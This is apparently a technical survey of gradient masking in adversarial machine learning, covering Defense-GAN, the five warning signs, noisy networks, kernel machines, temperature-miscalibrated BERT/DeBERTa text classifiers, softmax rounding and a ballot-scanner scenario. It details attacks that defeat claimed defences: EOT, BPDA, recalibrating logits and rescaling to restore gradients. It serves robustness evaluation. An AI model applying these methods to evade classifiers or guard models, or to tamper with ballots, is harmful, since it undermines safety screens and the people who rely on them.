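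Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons inside the network. Averaging just ten gradients per step was enough to bring its accuracy to 0%. The original evaluation used only a single gradient step. Some of the input transformations are both random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA to attack them. Accuracy with the strongest of these transformations fell from over 60% to 0%.

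### Vanishing and exploding gradients: Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z whose G(z) is closest to x and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. This should remove any adversarial change if the generator can produce only normal digits.

Defense-GAN's search takes many steps of gradient descent from several starting points. Differentiating through all of them is in effect differentiating through an extremely deep network, so the gradient is a product of many factors and tends to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Defense-GAN reports that this attack, with no limit on the size of the change, succeeded on 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and on less than 5% for the strongest.

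The remedy is reparameterisation. Suppose the classifier is f(g(x)), where g is the search. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then optimises z instead of x. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as h, because an ideal search would return any image that G produced unchanged. The attack solves

```
minimise over z:   ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))
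```

where ℓ is low when the classifier gets G(z) wrong. The gradient now passes through G once and skips the search. As the appendix to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports, this succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.0027 compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, contrary to the idea behind the defence.

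But reparameterisation succeeded only against an ideal version of Defense-GAN. The real search is imperfect and moves the image slightly away from G(z), which is enough to make the attack fail. Reparameterisation therefore refuted the principle of one defence but did not break any of the nine methods as implemented. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, with the identity as an approximation of the search, and this left 55% accuracy. That figure is only an upper bound on Defense-GAN's robustness, since a better approximation might lower it further. BPDA also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence with a different image generator, from 46% to 9%.

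### Five warning signs

Several of these failures had been visible in the original papers' own results. Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that evaluators should treat as signs of masked gradients:

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it should do better. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small move helps.
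2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if ignoring the gradients gives better results, the gradients are misleading. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples transferred from another model had left 67% accuracy, while the white-box attack left 80%.
3. **Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the image with one of a different class, so every classifier should fail. The success rates of 30% and under 5% against Defense-GAN were a clear instance.
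4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Drawing points at random within the limit is a very inefficient search. If 100,000 or more draws turn up an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is not working.
5. **A larger permitted change doesn't increase success.** The larger region contains the smaller one, so every adversarial example is still available and new ones should appear. A flat success rate, after a large increase in the limit, suggests that the attack can't make use of the extra room.

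These signs have since become routine tests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) included them in a long checklist and added others. For instance, doubling the number of iterations should not make an attack more successful, because a well-run attack will already have converged. The paper also recommends at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack, since a defence that thresholds its confidence scores can block score-based attacks too. Other researchers look for masking by plotting the loss around an image or computing numerical metrics.

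If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the white-box attack has certainly missed adversarial examples, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. Whether the cause is masking or a bad step size, the evaluator has to find a better attack. If none of the signs appears, the attacks are consistent with one another, but they may all be weak in the same way. Athalye and colleagues warned that the five behaviours may not cover every case of masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and adds that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of them.

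### A noisy network that passed all five checks

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018), an earlier defence of this sort, adds random noise to a network's weights in both training and use. Each weight v becomes v + αη, where η is drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. The network learns the noise strength α separately for each layer while training on adversarial examples.

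On CIFAR-10, a small network with this noise kept 45.94% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.14% for adversarial training alone. When Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off for testing, the same network fell to 31.45%. They asked whether the randomness was simply weakening the attack, and concluded from the five warning signs that it was not:

| Warning sign | Rakin and colleagues' evidence against it |
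|---|---|
| One-step beats iterative | FGSM left 54.48% accuracy, PGD 45.94% |
| Black-box beats white-box | A transfer attack left about 75% |
| Unbounded attacks fall short | PGD reduced accuracy to 0% at large ε |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | No sampling, since PGD finds adversarial examples at larger ε |
| A larger limit does not help | PGD's success rose with ε |

The fourth entry is an argument rather than a test. PGD's success at a larger ε doesn't establish what random sampling would find at the original ε. The second entry is also less certain than it looks, because the white-box attack wasn't obviously the stronger one. PGD, the white-box attack, caused errors on about 54% of images in the smaller network, while ZOO, a score-based attack, succeeded on 57.72% of 200 images against a larger version.

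Rakin and colleagues also raised the number of PGD steps to 100. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and remained above that of ordinary adversarial training. They reasoned that if noisy gradients were protecting the network, more steps would eventually have broken it. However, each step still followed the sign of a single noisy gradient rather than an average of several.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, did average them. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training, both with and without the noise, and attacked it at ε = 4/255. Ten-step PGD left 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they repeated the attack using EOT with 25 noise samples per step, the noisy network fell to 44.50%, so the noise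 had made it less robust. Under this attack, all five noise variants they tried on ResNet-50 did worse than the noiseless network at both ε = 2/255 and 4/255.

A transformer, a different type of network, showed the same pattern on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but with smaller differences. At ε = 4/255, its accuracy under PGD was 27.24% without noise and 31.07% with noise. EOT with five samples reduced the accuracy with noise to 25.90%.

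The noisy ResNet-50 was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 82.02% compared with 78.12%. One would expect both this higher accuracy and the model's lower robustness from training on weaker adversarial examples. The noise may have weakened the attack during training too, much as happened with thermometer encoding, although Popovic and colleagues didn't test this.

The five checks missed the problem because they mostly test whether a supposedly weaker attack outperforms a stronger one. Moderate noise makes each gradient less accurate but leaves it pointing in roughly the right direction. PGD therefore still beats FGSM, improves as the perturbation limit increases, and eventually succeeds on every image. The noise also disturbs the scores that black-box attacks rely on, so those attacks may not outperform PGD.

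Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper's clean result on the five checks and did not repeat all of them on their own networks, so their counterexample combines checks on CIFAR-10 with an attack on ImageNet. Their ImageNet results still agree with the first check, since PGD beat FGSM on every network. They cite eight papers that had used the five signs as a test for obfuscated gradients, and recommend adding EOT for any defence that uses randomness. The 2018 study had already listed EOT among its three remedies and called for attacks designed around each new defence, but a clean result on the checklist had been used in place of such an attack.

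### Gradient-free attacks on kernel machines

Comparing a gradient-free attack with PGD remains a common way to look for masking. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, needed such a comparison because they claim that kernel machines are more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to each training example:

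```
f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i)
```

The kernel K measures the similarity between two inputs, and training sets the weights α_i. The two main kernels in the study are the Gaussian, which is smooth, and the Laplacian, which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. Yadav and colleagues also tested random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine by passing the input through many random functions and training a linear classifier on the results.

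For the gradient-free attack, they used SPSA, the query-based method that Gomes had also used. SPSA estimates the gradient by finite differences, comparing the loss at two points a small distance either side of the input along a random direction. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had earlier compared SPSA and PGD image by image on adversarially trained networks. The two attacks performed nearly equally on almost all images, and SPSA did much better on only a few. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence that PGD was finding close to the worst permitted change.

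Yadav and colleagues found gradient masking in one family of models. The table shows some of their results at ε = 8/255. KMNIST contains images of handwritten Japanese characters, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Model | Data | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | KMNIST | 86.67% | 89.73% |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | KMNIST | 85.08% | 88.00% |
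| Laplacian support vector machine | KMNIST | 82.89% | 88.32% |
| Gaussian random features | Fashion-MNIST | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 84.62% | 30.12% |

In the first four rows, PGD is the stronger attack, as expected. The Laplacian random feature classifier looks about as robust as the exact kernel machines under PGD, but SPSA finds adversarial examples for most of the images. At ε = 20/255, accuracy is 81.08% under PGD and 8.55% under SPSA, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. SPSA's advantage over PGD is the second warning sign. The fifth is absent because PGD's success rises steadily with ε, so an evaluator who relied on that sign would have missed the problem.

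Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the random functions that approximate the Laplacian kernel. These are waves whose frequencies come from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces extremely large values. The gradient of a wave such as cos(w·x) is proportional to its frequency w, while its height never exceeds 1. A few waves with very high frequencies can therefore dominate the gradient even though they contribute little to the output. SPSA compares the loss at points a finite distance apart, so waves much shorter than that distance affect its estimate less. The Gaussian version also contains some high frequencies, but Yadav and colleagues say PGD can recover from them over several steps. They add that they have not fully characterised the effect.

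For the other models, they conclude that SPSA's weaker results confirm there is no gradient masking. This conclusion is too strong because they estimated each gradient from only 16 random directions, or 32 for kernel logistic regression, on images with 784 pixels. With so few directions, SPSA can be a weak attack even when gradients are not masked. The Laplacian support vector machine on KMNIST at ε = 40/255 kept 69.24% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 11.37% under PGD. An attack that much weaker than PGD could reveal severe masking, but it would probably miss a moderate loss of gradient signal like the one in the noisy networks.

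All their attacks on image data also used the cross-entropy loss, including the one component of AutoAttack that they ran. If a model is so confident that its loss rounds to zero, PGD gets no gradient and SPSA measures no difference in loss between its two points. Comparing the two attacks therefore cannot detect masking that affects both. This matters most for kernel logistic regression, which trains on the cross-entropy and gave some of the most striking results. With the Gaussian kernel, it kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at ε = 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. An attack on the logit margin would be a better test of the 73.4% figure than a second attack on the cross-entropy.

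## Overconfident text classifiers and temperature calibration

Extreme confidence also disrupts attacks on text, most of which don't use gradients. Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so text attacks usually try word substitutions and watch how the classifier's confidence changes. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tripled a text classifier's measured robust accuracy by changing its softmax temperature, without changing any of its predictions. They call the gain an "illusion of robustness", and an attacker can remove it by resetting the temperature.

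### How word-substitution attacks use confidence

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a score-based attack. It first ranks the words of a text x by how much the classifier's confidence in the true class y drops when each one is deleted:

```
I_i = p_y(x) − p_y(x without word i)
```

If a deletion flips the prediction, the score also includes the rise in the new class's probability. TextFooler then skips function words such as "the" and works down the ranking. For each word it collects up to 50 synonyms, discards those that change the part of speech or shift the sentence's meaning too far, and queries the classifier with the rest. If any flip the prediction, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers confidence in the true class, if any does, and moves on to the next word. On short film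 reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries per review.

Probability Weighted Word Saliency (PWWS), from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, chooses the substitutes first. For each word, it finds the synonym that lowers the true class's probability most and records the drop, ΔP_i. It also measures the word's saliency S_i, the drop when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. It then makes the substitutions in descending order of

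```
H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i
```

until the label changes.

Both attacks therefore depend on differences in confidence. With two classes and a logit margin m, the confidence in the true class is 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)). Suppose deleting a word lowers the margin from 5 to 4:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 0.9933 | 1 − 2 × 10^−22 | 0.50000125 |
| Confidence after | 0.9820 | 1 − 4 × 10^−18 | 0.50000100 |
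| Drop | 0.0113 | 4 × 10^−18 | 0.00000025 |

Between 0.5 and 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart. At T = 0.1, the computer stores both confidences as exactly 1, so the attacker sees no drop. At T = 1,000,000, the drop is about four times that spacing, so the attacker can still detect it, but a word that lowered the margin by only 0.1 would usually appear to have no effect. With C classes, a high temperature pushes every probability towards 1/C.

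Raina and colleagues say that extreme confidence makes the attacker's signal noisy. They ranked the words of each review by importance, once with the ordinary model and once with an overconfident copy. The average rank correlation between the two lists was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean the same order. For TextFooler, rounding must be the cause. With two classes, confidence always falls when the margin falls, so with unlimited precision the order would be the same at every temperature. Rounding produces ties instead. TextFooler keeps a substitution only if confidence drops, so if a text's confidence stays at exactly 1, the attack makes no progress unless a single substitution flips the label.

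### Identical predictions and different robust accuracy

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a transformer, on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. It classified 88.96% of unaltered test reviews correctly, with an average confidence of 97.08%. They made an overconfident copy by dividing the logits by a temperature far below 1, which raised the average confidence to 99.98%, and an underconfident copy by using a temperature far above 1, which lowered it to 50.00007%. They then ran attacks from the TextAttack software library with the default settings.

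The table shows robust accuracy before and after the attacker recalibrates the model by fitting a new temperature to clean data. The last two rows show results for separately trained models.

| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | PWWS | PWWS, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| Overconfident copy | 54.35% | 17.82% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
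| Underconfident copy | 20.98% | 21.89% | 25.17% | 27.58% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.22% | 18.79% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| Adversarial training (DDi-AT) | 56.54% | 18.36% | 61.07% | 23.08% |

The overconfident copy makes the same predictions as the ordinary model, so its true robust accuracy under TextFooler's limits cannot exceed 17.82%, even if attacking the copy gives a higher figure.

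Two other attacks gave less uniform results. DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters, left 20.11% accuracy on the ordinary model, 65.60% on the overconfident copy and 21.64% after recalibration. BAE, which uses BERT to propose substitutes, was much less sensitive to temperature, leaving 31.39%, 37.71% and 31.39% accuracy in the same three cases.

Underconfidence had a larger effect on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. There it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%, while overconfidence raised it to 84.79%. Having more than two classes may explain the difference. At a very high temperature, the softmax is approximately

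```
p_y ≈ (1/C) · (1 + (z_y − average logit) / T)
```

An attacker who lowers p_y is then lowering the true class's logit relative to the average of all classes. To change the predicted label, the attacker must lower that logit relative to the strongest wrong class. These goals are equivalent with two classes, but with four they can lead the attacker to choose different words.

The illusion arises when confidence is so close to 1 or 1/C that its changes are hard to measure. Miscalibration alone doesn't produce it. The ordinary model was already overconfident by about eight percentage points, and recalibrating it made no difference to the attacks.

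### Overconfidence from gradient normalisation

The last row of the table is a case where nobody set out to change the confidence. Adversarial training usually updates the network on one worst-case example per input. Latorre and colleagues had argued that such an update can make other adversarial examples worse, and proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) to avoid this. It finds several adversarial examples and combines the gradients they give for the network's weights, g_1 to g_M:

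```
g = Σ_m α_m g_m          weights α_m ≥ 0 that sum to 1, chosen to make ‖g‖ smallest
update direction = −g / ‖g‖
```

Raina and colleagues adapted the method to text by running PGD on the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. The resulting model, DDi-AT, had an average confidence of 99.97%. It kept 56.54% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, while models trained with four other kinds of adversarial training kept between 15% and 22%.

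They traced the overconfidence to the division by ‖g‖, which gives every update direction the same length. DDi-AT's average confidence was 96.98% without this normalisation and 97.16% with gradient clipping, which shortens only gradients above a set length. Adding normalisation to ordinary training raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%.

Raina and colleagues don't explain why normalisation has this effect, but the cross-entropy gradient may be the reason. It normally shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right answers, so well-fitted examples have little influence on further training. Normalisation gives a batch of such examples as much weight as a batch with errors. The batches contained only eight reviews each, so many of them probably had no errors. The network can lower the loss on those batches only by pushing the logits further apart.

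Normalisation also made a weaker defence look like the best one. Raina and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps that DDi-AT used during training, with three adversarial examples per input, and measured accuracy under PWWS:

| PGD steps in training | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |

The three-step version looked best in the uncalibrated figures but turned out to be the least robust. The versions with more steps stayed about ten percentage points above the ordinary model's 20.42%, so adversarial training may have had a benefit that overconfidence hid.

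### Two ways to choose the attacker's temperature

An attacker can restore the signal by rescaling the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did with distilled networks. The attacker then runs the attack on the rescaled copy and submits the resulting text to the original model. Raina and colleagues give two ways to choose the rescaling temperature, T_a.

The cheaper method is temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a classifier. The attacker takes clean texts with known labels and finds the temperature that makes those labels most likely:

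```
T_a = argmin_T  Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)
```

The other method is to run DeepWordBug on a validation set at different temperatures and pick the temperature that gives the lowest robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is high at both extremes of temperature and dips in between, so a standard one-dimensional search needs only a few trials.

The likelihood fit and the direct search worked about equally well on overconfident models. On the underconfident copy, the likelihood fit failed, and accuracy under PWWS rose slightly, from 25.17% to 27.58%. The direct search lowered accuracy to 20.86% under PWWS and to 17.82% under TextFooler, the same as for the ordinary model.

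The attacker's calibration seems to have failed because it had a vanishing gradient of its own. Raina and colleagues suggest a more general reason, that the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. When every probability is almost exactly 50%, the likelihood hardly depends on the temperature, and its gradient is only about one millionth. With a learning rate of 0.01, 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent would move T_a by less than 0.0001, but it needs to fall from about 1 to about one millionth. The average confidence after the fit was 50.00004%, so the fit had made almost no progress. A search over powers of ten would avoid this problem.

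Both methods need the model's logits, but not its weights or gradients. The likelihood fit also needs labelled clean texts, which Raina and colleagues note would look like innocent queries to a commercial service. The direct search sends many near-identical texts, which the service might detect and block. An attacker who gets only probabilities can still recover an overconfident model's margin by taking logarithms, unless the probabilities are rounded too coarsely. The margin of an underconfident model is harder to recover, because a confidence of 50.00007% is only about 12 floating-point steps above 50%, and most of the information about the margin has already been lost to rounding.

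Transferring examples from the ordinary model avoids the need for scores, but it was a poor test of DDi-AT. Accuracy was 52.47% on transferred TextFooler examples and 50.00% on transferred PWWS examples. Both figures are lower than those from the direct attacks, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, but far higher than the 18.36% and 23.08% that remained after recalibration.

Recalibrating a deployed model does not make it more robust. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) makes this point about guard models, which screen text for harmful content and sometimes classify paraphrases of the same text differently. Temperature scaling neither creates nor removes these inconsistencies if the decision threshold stays at a probability of 0.5.

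### Training at a temperature of 200

Raina and colleagues also claim that a high temperature during training improves genuine robustness. They divided DeBERTa's logits by 200 in training and removed the division for deployment, much as in defensive distillation but without a teacher network. They normalised the gradients as well, because this limited the loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews. The resulting model was extremely overconfident, so they recalibrated it by likelihood before measuring its robustness:

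| Attack | T = 1, recalibrated | T = 200, not recalibrated | T = 200, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 67.20% | 35.18% |

Recalibration removed most of the apparent gain but left 3 to 14 points, which came with a one-point drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews. High-temperature training also helped when combined with adversarial training, except against DeepWordBug when the training data already included DeepWordBug examples.

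Raina and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the larger gaps between logits, which they think make the predicted class harder to change. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Larger logits alone don't move the decision boundary, so a real gain would mean that training at a high temperature had also moved it.

The results also vary between datasets. On AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 reduced accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 29.46% to 23.50%. With about a tenth of the training data, the same change increased it from 32.33% to 38.33%. On a paraphrase-detection dataset, accuracy rose from 38.83% at a temperature of 1 to 43.92% at 10, then fell to 31.88% at 50.

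The tests after recalibration were fairly weak. Raina and colleagues used only the likelihood fit, not the direct search, though the two gave similar results on other overconfident models. A bigger limitation is that all four attacks were existing ones with default settings, and none was designed for this defence. Raina and colleagues class DeepWordBug as white-box, but Ren and colleagues describe it as black-box, so the evaluation may not have included any attack that follows the model's gradients. Raina and colleagues cite a transfer test as evidence that the gain is real, because TextFooler examples transferred from the ordinary model left 46.90% accuracy. But the same kind of transfer had left DDi-AT with 52.47%, even though its robustness was mostly illusory.

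There seems to be no published test of these text models with a stronger attack, so the recalibrated figures remain upper bounds. A similar claim about images gives some reason for caution. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them at a temperature of 1. These are their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255:

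| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At a training temperature of 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one point. Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at T = 1 keeps the gradients at full strength and so reveals the model's true sensitivity. However, a network trained at a high temperature produces oversized logits, which saturate the softmax at T = 1. Xuan and colleagues did not try dividing the logits by the training temperature, as Carlini and Wagner did against distillation in 2016. The jump in accuracy under attack, from 0.56% at a temperature of 10 to 91.09% at 30, also looks more like the result of vanishing gradients than of the decision boundary moving farther from the inputs.

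Xuan and colleagues concede that their models do not resist targeted attacks. They attribute PGD's failure to a gradient that points towards all the wrong classes at once, and they exclude attacks that pick a single wrong class from their definition of "untargeted". As with distillation, that distinction doesn't protect a classifier. Their models' results under Carlini and Wagner's attack may reflect some real robustness, but that attack left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero, so the attack was too weak to establish how robust their models are.

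### Attacks on confidence itself

Some attacks leave the predicted class alone and change only the confidence. This can do harm wherever people act on the score, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares this kind of attack with an ordinary one, using a photograph of a Samoyed. The ordinary attack, with ε = 0.03, made ResNet-50 label the dog an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. The "inverse" attack, with the same limit, kept the label Samoyed but reduced the confidence to 2.3%, which can still be the highest score among 1,000 classes. The paper proposes training on such images to correct underconfidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) develops a similar attack on graph neural networks, which classify items by their connections to other items, by altering the graph.

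Language models can also state their confidence in words, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests attacks that lower it. One of its measures is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For GPT-4, this error increased under attack in most cases. For Llama-3 70B, attacks could appear to reduce it, probably because the model was already overconfident and the attacks pushed its confidence down towards its accuracy. An attack on confidence can therefore succeed even when calibration error falls.

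*CalCErt* (2026) aims to guarantee an upper bound on the miscalibration of medical image classifiers under perturbation, rather than test for miscalibration. It derives the bound from calibration measured on clean data and a limit on how fast confidence can change as the image changes. It reports usable bounds across 220 combinations of task, network and perturbation. Limiting changes in confidence does not by itself prevent an attack from changing the predicted label. The confidence of Raina and colleagues' underconfident copy barely changed under attack, yet the copy was as easy to fool as the ordinary model.

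## Rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient and the losses that avoid them

When a text classifier's confidence rounds to exactly 1, a score-based attacker can no longer see the effect of a small change. Rounding also distorts the cross-entropy gradient that white-box attacks follow. As the margin grows, the true class's term in the gradient rounds to zero first. The wrong classes' terms remain until the margin is several times larger, so an attack can move in a bad direction well before its gradient vanishes.

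### Precision limits in standard softmax code

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain how this happens in training. Standard code subtracts the largest logit from all the others before it applies the exponential function, because exp(z) is too large for a 32-bit number once z exceeds about 88. If the true class t has the largest logit, its shifted logit is 0 and its exponential is 1. The denominator of the softmax is then 1 plus the wrong classes' exponentials, whose sum equals e^(−m):

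```
m   = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j)
p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))
```

Barron and colleagues call m the logit margin. With more than two classes, m is slightly smaller than the usual logit margin because it compares the true class with all the wrong classes combined, not just the strongest one.

A 32-bit floating-point number can be as small as 10^−38, but adding anything below about 6 × 10^−8 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once e^(−m) is that small, the code computes a denominator of 1 and a confidence p_t of 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is p_t − 1, so it becomes exactly zero. The limit depends on the number format:

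| Format | Limit on m | Total probability of the wrong classes at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16 bits, common in training) | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| fp32 (32 bits) | 16.6 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| fp64 (64 bits) | 36.7 | 1 × 10^−16 |

In bf16, therefore, a confidence of 99.7% is already enough to lose the true class's gradient.

The gradient for a wrong class j is p_j, which the code computes as exp(z_j − z_t) divided by the denominator. The code never adds the numerator to 1, so p_j stays accurate until it is too small for the number format to represent, which happens in fp32 when m reaches about 88.

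Barron and colleagues give the example of three logits, 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct. The usual logit margin is 18, and m is 18 − log 2, or 17.3, just past the fp32 limit:

| | Exact value | Standard code in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| Gradient for the true class's logit | −3.0 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong class's logit | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 1.5 × 10^−8 |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.0 × 10^−8 |

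Their corrected code computes the wrong classes' gradients and sets the true class's gradient to minus their sum. It therefore never adds e^(−m) to 1 before computing the true class's gradient, and all the gradients stay accurate up to m ≈ 88.

### A distorted direction before a zero gradient

Barron and colleagues tested the effect on training and not on attacks, so the consequences for an attacker are an inference from their formulas. The input gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients, each multiplied by the corresponding value from the table. Beyond the limit, the true class drops out of it:

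```
exact:             Σ_{j≠t} p_j ∇(z_j − z_t)
past the limit:    Σ_{j≠t} p_j ∇z_j
```

Suppose there are two classes, and brightening a pixel by one unit raises the true class's logit by 3 and the wrong class's by 1. This increases the margin by 2, so an attacker should darken the pixel. The exact cross-entropy gradient is −2p, where p is the wrong class's probability, but the rounded gradient is +p. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it brightens the pixel by a full step even though p is tiny. If the two logits move in opposite directions, the rounded gradient still has the correct sign.

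In fp32, an attack on a very confident classifier follows a distorted gradient while m is between about 17 and 88. Above 88, the gradient is zero, so the attack does not move. If the attack brings m below about 17, the gradient is correct again.

The returned confidence doesn't tell an attacker how far past the limit an image is. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) made three adversarial images that ResNet-50 labelled "radio" with a confidence of 1. Their largest logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000, whereas no genuine image in the ImageNet validation set exceeded about 52.

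Long training can push margins past the limit even when no one intends to mask gradients. Barron and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic with variants of Adam, a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its size. With the corrected loss, m kept growing unless they used weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. With weight decay, m levelled off near 18 at Adam's default setting. They say margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training, but two earlier studies had already found them in image classifiers.

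### Super-fitting

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented the vanishing gradient as a defence in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*. They trained networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for up to 30,000 epochs. Under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, a small convolutional network kept 83.72% accuracy, compared with 88.97% on unaltered images. ResNet-18 kept 68.75%, compared with 83.85%. The accuracy of undefended networks usually falls to about zero under this attack.

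They called the state "super-fitting" and attributed it to the cross-entropy gradient, which is zero once the wrong classes' logits are far enough below the true class's. They concluded that super-fitted models would resist all such attacks, including future ones. To reach this state sooner, they added a term to the training loss:

```
minimise   CE(z, y) + (max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y)
```

The new term is the logit margin with its sign reversed. Its slope is constant, so training keeps pushing the logits apart after the cross-entropy reaches zero. In a separate test with this term alone, the small network needed only 500 epochs and ResNet-18 needed 3,000.

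Yang and colleagues compared the small network with 38 published CIFAR-10 defences and ranked it first. It had 87.32% accuracy on unaltered images, 86.56% under 100-step PGD and 78.59% under A3, a stronger attack. But every attack used cross-entropy, including A3, which they switched from its usual margin loss. They report no accuracy under any other loss, so the paper doesn't show how much of the apparent robustness was real.

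The results of their weaker attacks suggest that the images often did not change at all. FGSM and a 20-step version of PGD without a random start both left accuracy exactly where it was on clean images, at 89.05% for the small network and 83.87% for ResNet-18. These attacks return the original image when the gradient is zero, which would produce this result. A3 probably did better because it chooses its starting point by following gradients of the logits, which bypass the softmax.

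The claim about future attacks is also wrong, because an attacker can keep the cross-entropy loss and divide the logits by a constant first, as Carlini and Wagner did against distillation. Two years before the super-fitting paper, Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, nearly every component of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

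### Ballot classifiers with zero gradients

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in undefended classifiers. Many US voters fill in a bubble next to a candidate's name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as marked or blank. In the study's scenario, an attacker at a ballot printer adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the scanner counts them as votes. The classifiers studied are common research models, not those of any scanner manufacturer.

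The researchers trained the models on small greyscale images of bubbles. Some models also saw "swatches", artificial marks close to the line between marked and blank. They then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the largest component of the gradient was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20 trained without swatches, it was zero on the first step for all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, SimpleCNN, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones.

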